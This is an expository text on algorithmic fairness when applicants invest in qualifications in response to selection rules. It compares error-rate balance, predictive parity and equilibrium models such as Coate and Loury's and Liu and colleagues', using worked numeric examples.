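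### How the cut-off changes the return

With the same test and the same stakes, the return depends on where the selector puts the cut-off.

| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | Return to investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 99% | 74% | about 2,500 |
| 0 | 95% | 50% | about 4,500 |
| 0.84 | 80% | 20% | about 6,000 |
| 1.49 | 57% | 7% | about 5,100 |
| 1.76 | 47% | 4% | about 4,300 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | about 900 |

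Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.84 turns away another 15% of qualified applicants but another 30% of unqualified ones, so the gap between their acceptance rates widens and the return on becoming qualified rises. Raising it further to 1.76 narrows the gap and lowers the return, because it turns away another 33% of qualified applicants but only another 16% of unqualified ones.

A small increase in the cut-off widens the gap as long as unqualified people are more likely than qualified people to score right at the cut-off. The two bell curves in the example cross at 0.84, halfway between their means, so a cut-off of 0.84 gives the largest return possible with this test.

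The selector could reach predictive parity either by raising B's cut-off to 1.76 or by lowering A's to −0.65. Raising B's cut-off would reduce the share of B's members who find training worthwhile from 25% to 18%. Lowering A's cut-off would reduce A's return from training to 2,500, because the selector would accept three-quarters of those who skip the course, and the share of A that trains would fall from 50% to 21%. Either change would also alter the base rates and therefore precision, so the selector would have to adjust the cut-off again.

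A cut-off of 3 in both groups also balances the error rates, but the return is only about 900, so equal error rates can leave everybody with almost no reason to train.

### What equal error rates do and do not guarantee

If acceptance is worth the same to everyone, equal error rates guarantee equal returns. Penn and Patty list equal stakes as a separate fairness criterion because a selector could balance the error rates and still attach different rewards to the same decision.

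Two groups can have the same return from becoming qualified even if their error rates differ. Suppose the selector accepts 90% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified in one group, and 70% and 10% in the other. The gap is 60 points in both groups, so the return is 6,000 in both, and two people with the same training cost will make the same choice. But each person in the first group can expect 2,000 more than someone in the second group who makes the same choice about training.

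Equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rate, does not guarantee equal returns. Suppose the selector accepts 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, but 20% of the unqualified in A and 40% of the unqualified in B. The return is still 6,000 in A but only 4,000 in B, and about 167 members of B train instead of 250. B has the weaker incentive even though its qualified applicants are as likely to be accepted as A's and its unqualified applicants are twice as likely. An auditor who checked only for equal opportunity, or only for harm to B's applicants, would therefore find no problem.

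Equal returns lead to unequal investment when costs differ, which is why A has twice as many qualified people as B. A gap would remain even with a perfect test, which would raise the return to the full 10,000 and lead 83% of A and 42% of B to qualify. With the present test and stakes, the selector could equalise the base rates only by lowering A's return. A return of 3,000 in A and 6,000 in B would leave 250 qualified people in each group, which is 250 fewer in A than now.

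### Preferring the other group's treatment

The 90% and 70% groups have the same incentive to train, but members of one would rather be in the other. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) call a rule envy free if nobody who knows the rule and their own costs would rather be judged as a member of the other group. They prove that when there are only two decisions and people's preferences don't depend on their group, a rule is envy free exactly when it satisfies error-rate balance.

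One direction of the proof is simple. If the error rates are equal, each person can expect the same outcome under either group's treatment, so no one has reason to envy the other group.

For the other direction, take a person whose costs are so low that they would train under either group's treatment. They expect r × TPR − c, and c is the same under either treatment, so they are indifferent only if the two true positive rates are equal. A person whose costs are so high that they would never train expects r × FPR, and is indifferent only if the false positive rates are equal. Patty and Penn assume that both groups contain people of both kinds, so if either rate differed between the groups, somebody would have reason to envy the other group.

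In the example, nobody envies anybody under the common cut-off of 0.84. Suppose the selector raises B's cut-off to 1.76, and consider a member of B whose training would cost 5,000. Under A's cut-off, this person would train and expect to gain 8,000 − 5,000 = 3,000. Under B's cut-off, they would expect to lose about 300 by training, so they don't train and expect to gain about 400. Members of B who would never train are also worse off, because the value of their chance of getting in by mistake falls from 2,000 to 400.

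The comparison is deliberately narrow in that people who imagine changing groups keep their own costs. A rule can therefore be envy-free even if B's members wish their training costs were as low as those of A's members. Patty and Penn compare this to asking whether someone would prefer to grow up to be a doctor or a lawyer, not whether they would prefer to be born rich or poor. They mention a version that compares people before they know their costs, but say it is often impossible to satisfy when costs differ between groups.

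The theorem's apparent conflict with Long's argument that unequal error rates give nobody a reason to prefer another group comes from different assumptions about what changes when someone switches groups. Long's student has already written the paper and would hand in the same one in either class. Patty and Penn's applicant takes on both the cut-off and the test accuracy of the other group, though they acknowledge that envy could instead be defined with each person keeping their own measurement error. Unequal error rates caused by different cut-offs therefore give people a reason for envy under either definition. If the rates differ only because one group's scores are noisier, whether anyone has a reason for envy depends on whether the noise comes from the test or from the person taking it.

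With three or more decisions, equal error rates still rule out envy, but a rule can be envy free without them. Suppose a university offers full places worth 10,000 and part-time places worth 5,000. Of its qualified applicants from A, 70% get a full place, 20% get a part-time place and 10% get nothing. Of those from B, 60% get a full place and 40% get a part-time place. A qualified applicant's expected reward is therefore 8,000 in both groups. If unqualified applicants also face the same chances in both groups, and everyone values the places at those amounts, the rule is envy free, even though the university rejects qualified applicants only from A. This cannot happen with two decisions, because the expected reward then determines the chance of acceptance.

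Patty and Penn prove a parallel result about what happens after the decision. They call a rule prejudice free if nobody would rather have received their decision as a member of the other group. People might want to switch because someone else, such as a loan officer or an employer, will see both the decision and the person's group and draw conclusions. Prejudice freeness is equivalent to predictive parity, in the stronger form that also covers rejected people, if and only if a good reputation is worth the same in both groups.

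To see why that condition matters, suppose an accepted applicant's later pay is 20,000 times the probability that they are qualified. With the common cut-off, accepted members of A get 16,000 and accepted members of B get about 11,400, so those in B would rather have been accepted as members of A. If B's members worked in a trade that paid 28,000 times that probability instead, the two amounts would be equal even though precision differed.

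Patty and Penn conclude that a rule generally cannot be both envy free and prejudice free, which restates the conflict between the two criteria in terms of what people want.

### The rule that leads most people to qualify

Nothing so far determines which error rates the selector should aim for. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) finds that if the aim is to change behaviour as much as possible, the best rule satisfies error-rate balance.

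Their model is about crime. A court sees a noisy signal of whether someone is guilty and announces its decision rule in advance. People compare what they would gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the difference between the chance of conviction if guilty and the chance if innocent. The groups may differ in their access to legal work or in how much a conviction would hurt them, but the distribution of signals among guilty people is the same in both groups, as is the distribution among innocent people.

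Obeying the law corresponds to being qualified, and acquittal corresponds to acceptance. Swapping the labels replaces TPR − FPR with (1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR), which is the same number, so deterring crime and encouraging training are the same problem.

Widening the gap can only reduce a group's crime rate, so the court should make the gap as wide as possible in each group. It does this by convicting whenever a guilty person is more likely than an innocent one to produce the observed signal. That comparison does not depend on the group's costs or crime rate, so the court uses the same standard for everybody and the error rates match across groups.

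For the selector in the example, the best rule is to accept any score that is more likely to come from a qualified person, that is, any score above 0.84. No other cut-off would lead more of B's members to train, even though training costs them twice as much. Corbett-Davies and Goel's single probability cut-off, which for B is a score of 1.49, would reduce B's return to about 5,100, and about 40 fewer people in B would train.

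Jung and colleagues explain that a person's group may help to predict what the person did, but people cannot change their group by behaving differently. A selector who takes group into account weakens the connection between what people do and how they are treated. This does not refute Corbett-Davies and Goel, because their main argument assumes that behaviour is fixed. The choice between the two rules depends on whether people change their behaviour in response to the rule and whether the selector cares about that.

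Many selectors have other aims. *Classification in Equilibrium* compares designers with different goals. One wants as many people as possible to comply, another wants to accept people only if they are likely enough to have complied, and a "predatory" designer wants people to fail and then rejects them. An ordinary employer is closest to the second. At a score of 0.84, a member of B is only 25% likely to be qualified, so once people have trained, that employer will be tempted to raise B's cut-off.

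Aiming for accuracy can be worse still. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) shows that when behaviour responds to the rule, the most accurate rule may favour the people who are less likely to have done the desirable thing. This can happen because a selector can avoid mistakes by discouraging people as well as by judging them well. In the example, if a selector rejected everybody, nobody would train, so every rejection would be correct.

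The same can happen to one group alone. In an appendix, Patty and Penn describe a rule that rejects everyone in one group and selects from the other based on applicants' signals. If nobody in the rejected group would train without a reward, the rule is perfectly accurate for the group it discriminates against. An auditor would find 1,000 correct rejections in B and could not calculate a true positive rate, since B would have no qualified applicants. Incentives depend on the chances people would face if they trained, which an auditor could estimate from past decisions only if some people had trained.

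### Tests that work better for one group

Jung and colleagues' result holds only if the selector sees signals equally often in both groups and the signals are equally informative. They think neither condition is likely to be met exactly.

In one extension, the police choose how often to inspect each group, and the court sees a signal only from people they inspect. The crime-minimising rule still equalises the error rates among those people, but a group inspected half as often faces half the deterrent. Something similar happens if an employer reads every application from A but only half of those from B, and rejects the rest unread. The error rates are equal among the applications it reads, but a qualified member of B now has a 40% chance of acceptance and an unqualified one a 10% chance, so the return is 3,000. An auditor would notice this only by counting the unread applications as rejections.

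Unequal returns are harder to avoid when scores separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group than in the other. Suppose the average scores of qualified and unqualified people are only 1 standard deviation apart in B, compared with 1.68 in A. The best cut-off for B is again halfway between the two averages. At that cut-off, the selector accepts 69% of B's qualified applicants and 31% of its unqualified ones, so the return from becoming qualified is about 3,800. The table compares three policies.

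| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | People who qualify, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible return in each group | 6,000 | 3,800 | about 660 |
| Equal false positive rates of 23% | 6,000 | 3,700 | about 650 |
| Equal returns | 3,800 | 3,800 | about 480 |

The selector cannot raise B's return above 3,800 with this test, so it can equalise the returns only by reducing A's. Requiring only equal false positive rates makes the outcome only slightly worse. Jung and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds for crime whenever scores follow bell curves, or certain similar distributions, and the test separates one group better than the other. A rule with no equality requirement leads to the least crime, equalising either error rate alone leads to more, and equalising deterrence leads to the most. For symmetrical curves like these, it makes no difference which error rate the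 court equalises.

This comparison considers one error rate at a time. Full error-rate balance, which requires both rates to match, also makes the returns equal, so it can do no better than the last row of the table. If the test works equally well for everyone, a regulator can have both error-rate balance and the largest possible incentive, but if it is worse for B, requiring error-rate balance results in about 180 fewer qualified people in A and no more in B.

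The ordering can change with other kinds of scores. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, one group's signals are a mirror image of the other's, with the long tail on the opposite side. The largest possible gap is then the same in both groups, so the best rule equalises deterrence. Under that rule, the court convicts innocent people at a higher rate in one group and acquits guilty people at a higher rate in the other. Equalising either error rate would increase crime.

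Equalising the crime rates themselves leads to less crime than equalising deterrence only if the signals are sufficiently better for the group more inclined to commit crimes. In selection, the test would have to work sufficiently better for the group with the higher costs of becoming qualified, but it often works worse for that group.

Jung and colleagues suggest treating unequal error rates as a symptom. If a selector is trying to encourage training and the rates still differ, the cause may be that the test is less informative about one group or that the selector sees fewer of its members. They think it may be premature to impose fairness constraints in that situation, and would first examine the data the rule uses. The numbers support this view, since giving B a test as good as A's would raise the number of qualified people in B from 160 to 250 without taking anything from A.

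Jung and colleagues see a practical advantage for regulators in using error rates. A common way to test for discrimination is to check whether borderline applicants from different groups turn out equally well. To do this, the regulator must identify the borderline applicants, which is hard when the selector had information that the regulator lacks. The regulator can calculate error rates without identifying these applicants, but must know the true outcomes of rejected applicants.

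### When acceptance is worth more to qualified people

The investment condition assumes that acceptance is worth the same to qualified and unqualified people. Patty and Penn also work out a version without this assumption. If acceptance is worth v to a qualified person and u to an unqualified one, a person trains when:

c < v × TPR − u × FPR

If a loan is worth 10,000 to a borrower who can repay and 2,000 to one who will default, and the lender accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, the return from becoming qualified is 8,000 − 400 = 7,600. This is well above the 6,000 return when the loan is worth 10,000 to both, because an unqualified applicant now gains less from being accepted by mistake.

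Equal error rates still give equal returns if v and u are the same in both groups, but an equal gap no longer guarantees them. Rates of 90% and 30% give a return of 8,400, while rates of 70% and 10%, which have the same gap, give 6,800. A regulator who is unsure what acceptance is worth to unqualified people therefore has a reason to ask for equal error rates and not just an equal gap.

### What applicants have to know

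People act on the return they expect, which may differ from the one the selector's figures imply. In *The Disparate Equilibria*, people judge their prospects by how the selector has rewarded others in their group, assuming that training would give them features like those of the group's qualified members. A person can apply the condition without knowing the formula behind a score, as long as they have a rough idea of how often people like them get in with the qualification and how often without it.

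Even this may be a lot to expect. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of research on people who adapt to algorithms, Podimata (2025) observes that most models assume people fully know the rule, which they seldom do. Researchers have modelled partial knowledge in several ways, but none has become standard.

Applicants' mistaken beliefs can undo the effect of equal error rates. Suppose that members of B think the selector accepts 60% of its qualified applicants, but it actually accepts 80%. They expect a return of 4,000 instead of 6,000, and about 167 of them train instead of 250. The selector could not detect the problem from its records, because the error rates are equal.

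A 2022 model by Bechavod and colleagues, described by Podimata, gives some reason to expect such differences between groups. In the model, people work out the rule from their peers' experiences, so each group forms its own idea of it. Some groups can end up less qualified than before, even if the selector chooses the rule to maximise welfare. In the example, a member of A with twenty acquaintances in the group knows about ten qualified people, while a member of B knows about five. B's members therefore have less evidence about whether the qualification helps, and one or two unlucky rejections could discourage them.

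### Improvement and gaming

The condition also assumes that effort makes people more qualified. Podimata distinguishes features that affect the true outcome from features that are only correlated with it. Paying off a debt raises a person's credit score and makes them more likely to repay the next loan, while opening extra credit accounts may raise only the score. Similarly, a student can improve by studying harder, or can get a better class rank by moving to a weaker school. The survey cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that designing a rule that rewards improvement and discourages gaming requires working out what causes the outcome. A selector who knows only that a feature predicts success cannot tell whether rewarding it encourages improvement or gaming.

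Gaming the test reduces the return to real training. Suppose an unqualified person can spend 1,000 to learn tricks that raise their chance of acceptance from 20% to 50%, and that the tricks do nothing for qualified people. Someone who games the test can expect 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000, compared with 2,000 for someone who does nothing. A person will now train only if 8,000 − c is more than 4,000, so the return to training falls from 6,000 to 4,000. If only members of A can learn the tricks, they have less reason to train than members of B, although A's unqualified members are better off.

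A selector may respond to gaming by tightening the rule, which can hurt people who never gamed it. Podimata discusses two 2019 papers on this. Milli and colleagues found that making a rule robust to gaming can disproportionately burden disadvantaged groups. In a model by Hu and colleagues, where gaming costs some groups more than others, the selector's only mistakes are rejecting some qualified members of the disadvantaged group and accepting some unqualified members of the advantaged one. Both mistakes narrow the gap between the TPR and the FPR. These results are theoretical, and Podimata says the field has yet to find a concrete setting in which to apply its insights.

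Selectors often give the risk of gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret, but secrecy also makes it harder for applicants to find out whether training would be worthwhile. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the risk is smaller than selectors suggest. They define gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. This excludes using knowledge of a rule to become more eligible, or to correct a mistake the rule would have made about them.

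On their account, disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only under four conditions. The selector's measures must be imperfect enough to allow gaming. The disclosure must concern something people can change, which rules out age or a past criminal record. The change must be worthwhile for them, and it must improve their result without improving their real eligibility. Telling applicants that an employer looks for a certain programming skill fails the last condition if the only practical way to pass the test is to learn the skill. Telling them which keywords a CV-screening program counts could meet all four.

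Cofone and Strandburg also point out that selectors may have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias or a badly designed rule. They propose that regulators first ask for error rates and the distribution of decisions across groups, which selectors can disclose without helping anyone game the rule, and demand more information if those figures look suspicious. The proposal is meant to hold selectors to account, but the figures would also help applicants. Someone in B who reads that the employer accepts 80% of qualified applicants from their group and 20% of unqualified ones can work out what training is worth to them without learning how to fake being qualified.

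## Forecasting where qualification rates settle

We can use the return to investing to forecast how many people will train under a given cut-off, but only for one intake. When those people apply, the selector faces a different base rate. If it adjusts the cut-off in response, the return to investing changes for the next intake.

The employer that accepts anyone at least 50% likely to be qualified does so because a bad hire costs it as much as a good one earns. Its cut-off of 1.49 for group B reduces the share of B that trains from 25% to 21%. With a base rate of 21%, a member of B who scores 1.49 is only about 45% likely to be qualified, so the employer raises the cut-off to 1.63, and the share that trains falls to 20%. Later rounds bring smaller changes, and B settles at a base rate of 18% with a cut-off of 1.73, whereas a one-off calculation would have stopped at 21%. This is an equilibrium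 because neither the employer nor the applicants would gain by changing what they do, given what the other does. Group A is already in equilibrium, at a cut-off of 0.84 and a base rate of 50%.

According to *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025), measures of long-term fairness typically compare groups' qualifications at equilibrium. Checking a rule once is a poor substitute for this comparison. A central finding of this research, according to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), is that decisions that are fair in every round may not be fair over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

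### How identical groups come apart

Coate and Loury's model has two curves, one for the employer and one for the workers. Let p be the share of a group that the employer believes to be qualified, and let k be its gain from a good acceptance divided by its loss from a bad one. Let L(s) be the likelihood of a score s from an unqualified person divided by the likelihood of the same score from a qualified person. The employer accepts a worker who scores s if:

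k ≥ [(1 − p) ÷ p] × L(s)

Higher scores are relatively more common among the qualified, so L(s) falls as s rises. The employer's best policy is therefore to accept everyone above some cut-off, which is lower when the employer believes more people are qualified. In the example, the employer's k is 1.

The workers' curve comes from the investment condition. For each cut-off, it gives the share of the group whose training costs less than the return. The share is zero if the cut-off is so low that everyone gets in or so high that nobody does, and it peaks at the cut-off where L(s) is 1, which is 0.84 in the example. The workers' curve therefore has a hump, while the employer's curve slopes downwards.

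An equilibrium is a point where the curves cross, because the employer's belief then leads to a cut-off that makes the belief true. Coate and Loury prove that if the workers' curve rises above the employer's at any point, the curves cross at least twice at base rates above zero. A base rate of zero is also an equilibrium if nobody trains without a reward, because an employer that believes nobody is qualified accepts nobody, so nobody trains.

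Some of these equilibria are unstable. After a small error in the employer's belief, the process returns to a crossing only if the employer's curve is steeper there than the workers'. For B in the example, 18% and zero are both stable. An unstable crossing lies between them, well below 1%, so B would fall to zero only if hardly anyone in it were qualified to begin with.

The problem is more serious when two substantial base rates are both stable. Coate and Loury show this with a test whose result can be pass, fail or unclear. The following figures satisfy their conditions. Training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10,000, and acceptance is worth 7,000 to an applicant. Of the qualified, 70% pass and 30% get an unclear result. Of the unqualified, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. A bad acceptance costs the employer one and a half times what a good one earns, so it accepts people with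 unclear results only if they are at least 60% likely to be qualified.

| | Employer accepts unclear results | Employer rejects unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| **TPR** | 100% | 70% |
| **FPR** | 20% | 0% |
| **Return to investing** | 5,600 | 4,900 |
| **Base rate** | 56% | 49% |
| **Chance that someone with an unclear result is qualified** | 66% | 59% |

If the employer accepts applicants with unclear test results, enough people train to justify accepting them, but too few do if it rejects them. Two groups with the same costs and the same test can therefore settle at qualification rates of 56% and 49%, with different error rates, because the employer started with different beliefs about them.

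The employer's beliefs are accurate in both cases. Coate and Loury argue that group membership is informative only because employers expect it to be, so an observer who attributes the gap to an inherent limitation of the lower group is mistaken. The gap is also wasteful, because workers in the lower group would be better off in the other equilibrium and the employer would have better applicants. But no single employer can bring this about, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet.

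Patty and Penn note that such models do not explain why employers and workers would all condition their behaviour on an otherwise irrelevant trait. Past discrimination is an obvious candidate, but it comes from outside the model. They also point out that the rule in one equilibrium may satisfy fairness criteria that the rule in another violates. For example, an employer would have balanced error rates and equal precision if both groups' qualification rates were 56%, but would fail on both criteria with the same test if one group's rate were 49%.

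Coate and Loury say that the simplest remedy would be to make employers treat equal scores equally. The groups would then have the same incentives and train at the same rate. They set this aside because a regulator would need to see everything the employer sees. Error-rate balance would have the same effect in their model, where scores mean the same in both groups. A regulator could check it from decisions and true outcomes, without seeing the scores. But it would not guarantee the better equilibrium. With the figures above, if more than about 86% of workers came from the group that started at 49%, an employer that had to treat everyone alike would reject all unclear results, and both groups would end up at 49%.

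### The patronizing equilibrium

Coate and Loury were mainly interested in affirmative action, which they model as demographic parity, a requirement that the employer accept the same share of each group. They wanted to know whether imposing this requirement temporarily would permanently change employers' beliefs.

Suppose the group at 56% is a large majority and the group at 49% is a small minority. The employer accepts 65% of the majority and 34% of the minority. If the majority makes up more than about 91% of workers, the employer loses less by closing this gap by accepting more of the minority than by rejecting more of the majority. Accepting every minority worker with an unclear result raises the minority's acceptance rate to 59%. To reach 65%, the employer must also accept about 14% of the minority workers who clearly fail.

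This weakens the reason to train, because untrained people now have a better chance of getting in. The minority's return falls to about 4,800 and its base rate to 48%. The employer then has to accept more of those who fail to keep the acceptance rates equal, which lowers the return again. The process settles when 44% of the minority is qualified and the employer accepts 21% of those who fail. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The minority's base rate is lower than before the policy, and the employer's low opinion of the group is still correct.

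| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance rate** | 65% | 65% |
| **TPR** | 100% | 100% |
| **FPR** | 20% | 37% |
| **Return to investing** | 5,600 | 4,400 |
| **Base rate** | 56% | 44% |

The outcome satisfies demographic parity. It also satisfies equal opportunity, because the employer accepts every qualified worker in both groups. The minority has less to gain from training, but this shows up only in the false positive rates, so error-rate balance would rule the outcome out.

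The same requirement also allows an equilibrium in which both groups reach 56%, but it is unstable. If the employer has even a slight doubt about the minority, it meets the requirement by accepting a few people who fail. A few more people then decide not to train, and the doubt grows.

Whether a patronizing equilibrium can arise depends on how the acceptance rate responds to the cut-off. Raising the cut-off excludes people who would have got in. But if the cut-off is below the peak of the workers' curve, raising it also leads more people to train, and qualified people are more likely to get in. If the first effect always outweighs the second, a higher cut-off always lowers the acceptance rate. Two groups with the same costs and the same acceptance rate must then face the same cut-off, so equal acceptance removes the stereotype. Coate and Loury say that, as a rough guide, this happens if the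 test is not very informative, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even with the strongest possible incentive.

If the second effect outweighs the first somewhere, they prove that patronizing equilibria exist for some range of stakes and employer payoffs, provided the minority is small enough. The minority's size matters because the requirement acts like a tax on each majority acceptance that funds a subsidy for each minority acceptance. If the minority is 5% of workers, the subsidy per person is 19 times the tax per person, so nearly all the adjustment is in the minority's standard.

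In the running example, the largest possible return is 6,000, which is no more than the average training cost in A and only half the average cost in B. By Coate and Loury's guide, two groups would not end up in a patronizing equilibrium if they both had A's costs or both had B's. But A and B have different costs, and for such groups Coate and Loury find that even a modest push towards equal acceptance widens the gap in base rates if both groups' cut-offs start below the peak. If both start above it, a modest push narrows the gap.

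The employer that wants everyone it accepts to be at least 50% likely to be qualified sets A's cut-off at 0.84, where the incentive to train peaks, and B's at 1.73. Accepting more of B would therefore encourage its members to train, up to a point. If the employer kept A's cut-off and accepted both groups at equal rates, it would have to lower B's cut-off to about 0.30, and 22% of B would train. That is more than the 18% who train without any requirement but fewer than the 25% who train when both groups face a cut-off of 0.84.

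### When one rule has to fit two kinds of applicant

Coate and Loury assume that a score means the same thing in both groups. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, by Lydia Liu and colleagues, drops that assumption. The selector can use any number of features, and these may differ between qualified people in different groups, for instance because referees praise men and women for different traits. In each round, new applicants see the current rule and decide whether to train. The selector then switches to the rule that earns it the most from the new mix of applicants. It gains a fixed amount from each qualified person it accepts and loses a fixed amount on each unqualified one.

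If some rule sorts everyone in every group correctly, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone is qualified. In that equilibrium, everyone whose training cost is below the full stakes trains, which in the example means 83% of A and 42% of B. Liu and colleagues also prove that a nearly perfect rule does nearly as well for a single group, unless almost everyone or almost no one is qualified at the start. If both error rates could be as low as 2%, their result implies that B on its own would reach a qualification rate of at least 37.5% from any starting rate between 20% and 80%. The result gives no such guarantee when the error rates are 20%.

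The case is harder when each group has a perfect rule but no single rule is perfect for both. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, scores run from 0 to 1 and the selector must use one cut-off for everybody. The qualified applicants are those who score above 0.4 in the first group and above 0.8 in the second. Training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and acceptance is worth 0.6, so at most 60% of a group will train.

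| Cut-off | Base rate, first group | Base rate, second group | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | No |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | Yes |

A cut-off of 0.4 classifies the first group perfectly but admits half of the second group's unqualified members, which halves that group's return to training. A cut-off of 0.8 classifies the second group perfectly but rejects two-thirds of the first group's qualified members. The group that the cut-off suits has more reason to train, and its training then makes that cut-off profitable to keep. At 0.57 the two groups train equally, but any small disturbance moves the selector towards 0.4 or 0.8.

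The same thing happens when neither group is at an inherent disadvantage. Liu and colleagues describe two symmetric groups, each with a rule that classifies its own members perfectly. Suppose each group's rule misjudges a fifth of the other group's qualified members and a fifth of its unqualified members. Under either rule, the gap between the TPR and the FPR is then 100 percentage points in the group the rule fits and 60 in the other. A rule halfway between the two misjudges a tenth of the qualified members and a tenth of the unqualified members in both groups, so the gap is 80 points in each and the error rates balance. This is an equilibrium, but it is unstable, and the selector earns less from it than from using either group's perfect rule.

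The instability arises because the selector fits its rule to one group, which then trains more. If the selector gains more from a good acceptance than it loses on a bad one, it chooses the group with more qualified people. Training widens that group's lead, so the selector keeps fitting its rule to them. If bad acceptances matter more, the selector chooses the group with fewer qualified people. That group eventually overtakes the other, the selector switches, and the two groups alternate forever.

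An unregulated selector would therefore not keep error rates balanced, even if they started out balanced. A regulator could hold it to the halfway rule by requiring balance in every round. The drawback is that the gap in the favoured group would shrink from 100 points to 80.

Unequal training costs further disadvantage the group with the higher costs. Suppose A and B were the mirror-image groups, but training cost more for B, and the selector gained more from accepting a qualified applicant than it lost from accepting an unqualified one. Even under the rule that is perfect for B, only 42% of B would train, compared with 50% of A. The selector would still find more qualified people in A, so it would switch to the rule that suits A and stay there, with base rates of 83% in A and 25% in B. Liu and colleagues prove that when costs differ this much, the lopsided equilibrium is the only one in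 which anybody trains.

### Separate rules for each group

When each group has its own perfect rule, a selector who uses a different rule for each group allows every group to reach the highest base rate that its costs allow. No group does worse than it would under any shared rule.

Real tests are rarely perfect for anyone, and separate cut-offs can then trap a group at a low qualification rate. In the running example, suppose the employer that values good and bad hires equally must use one cut-off for everybody and refits it each round to the combined pool. The cut-off settles at about 1.19, with base rates of 48% in A and 24% in B. With separate cut-offs, the base rates are 50% and 18%. A's qualified members keep the shared cut-off lower, and B loses this benefit when the employer judges it alone. B loses more than A gains, so the total number of qualified people falls from about 714 to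 about 681.

The loss can be much larger if a group has several stable base rates of its own. A group that starts near the lowest rate may stay there under a separate rule, whereas under a shared rule its members would have had enough reason to train, and the group's rate would have risen.

Liu and colleagues looked for these effects in a simulation based on American credit scores. They used aggregate figures on 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had published by race. People counted as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months. For each racial group, they fitted smooth curves to the scores of those who repaid and those who defaulted. The curves overlapped a great deal in every group, so no rule came close to separating the two perfectly. They then ran their model assuming that people chose whether to become able to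 repay.

When training costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the final base rates of the white and Asian groups and lowered those of the black and Hispanic groups, but by less than 3 percentage points. The effects were much larger when the distribution of costs had two peaks. Liu and colleagues ran this version with only the Asian and Hispanic groups, and chose the peaks so that one group would have several stable base rates under a separate rule. If that group's starting base rate was too low or too high, it ended up well below where it would have settled under a shared rule.

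People with similar training costs make the same choice, so the effect of a fall in the return depends on how costs are distributed. If costs are evenly spread, a small fall discourages a few people. If a quarter of a group could train for about 5,500, a fall in the return from 6,000 to 5,100 would discourage all of them, and the selector would respond to a much lower base rate.

The simulation shows that the trap is possible with realistic scores, but not that it is common. The scores are real, but the costs and behaviour are invented, and Liu and colleagues chose the two-peaked costs to produce several equilibria. They warn against reading the results as policy advice. A recession may also cause a sound business to default, however well its owner prepared. And the model assumes the selector knows every group's error rates exactly, while a real lender learns only whether the people it accepted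 repay.

Lending also has a kind of feedback that these models leave out. In Liu and colleagues' model, people respond to the prospect of acceptance. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) instead models how acceptance changes people, with a borrower's score rising after repayment and falling after default. The paper cites earlier work on a model of this kind, which found that continually imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity can widen the gap between groups, sometimes by more than maximising profit does, because too many loans go to people who then default.

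Jabbari and Wang define fairness as a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores. Meeting the limit in a single round can cost the lender almost all its profit, even when the groups are nearly identical. Over many rounds, the lender can meet it at little cost by accepting people whose scores it expects to rise, even though it expects to lose money on them at first. In this model, a false positive harms the applicant as well as the lender. If the 150 unqualified applicants accepted from B in the running example were borrowers, their loans could lower B's later scores even while the error rates balanced.

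### Hiding which group an applicant belongs to

A selector that does not know an applicant's group has to use the same rule for everyone, which balances the error rates if the test works equally well in both groups. "Ban the box" policies attempt to do this by stopping employers from asking about criminal records early in the hiring process. Some American employers have adopted them voluntarily, and some states and cities require them.

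Patty and Penn (2023) show in *Ban the Box?* that hiding the information can help or harm employers and applicants, in any combination. In their model, some people in each group can train for less than the job pays, and their share is higher in the advantaged group. As in Coate and Loury's example, the test can produce a clear pass, a clear fail or an unclear result, and the employer's only real decision is how to treat the unclear results.

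The following figures fit the model. A job pays 10,000, and a qualified worker produces 20,000 for the employer while an unqualified one produces nothing. The employer therefore accepts an applicant with an unclear test result if that person is at least 50% likely to be qualified. Half of people without records and a fifth of people with records can afford training, which costs them 6,000. The test clearly fails 80% of the unqualified but clearly passes only 40% of the qualified.

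If the employer can see records, it rejects applicants who have a record and an unclear result, because they are at most 43% likely to be qualified. Training therefore gives a person with a record only a 40% chance of a job, which is worth 4,000, less than the training costs. As a result, nobody with a record trains, and the employer hires none of them. The employer accepts people without records who have unclear results, so everyone in that group who can train does.

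Now suppose the employer cannot see records, and half of the applicants have one. If everyone who can train does so, someone with an unclear result is about 62% likely to be qualified. The employer therefore accepts everyone with an unclear result, the return rises to 8,000 for people with records, and those who can train do. People without records are no worse off, and the employer gains about 400 for each applicant with a record. It could not have made this gain if it could see records, because once people with records had trained, it would have been tempted to reject those with unclear results. Patty and Penn describe hiding the information as a way for the employer to commit itself.

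If 90% of applicants have records, then under the same policy someone with an unclear result would be at most 47% likely to be qualified, so the employer rejects everyone with an unclear result. The return is then 4,000 for everybody, so nobody trains and nobody gets a job. The error rates a trained or untrained applicant would face are the same in both groups, but at those rates no one has a reason to train.

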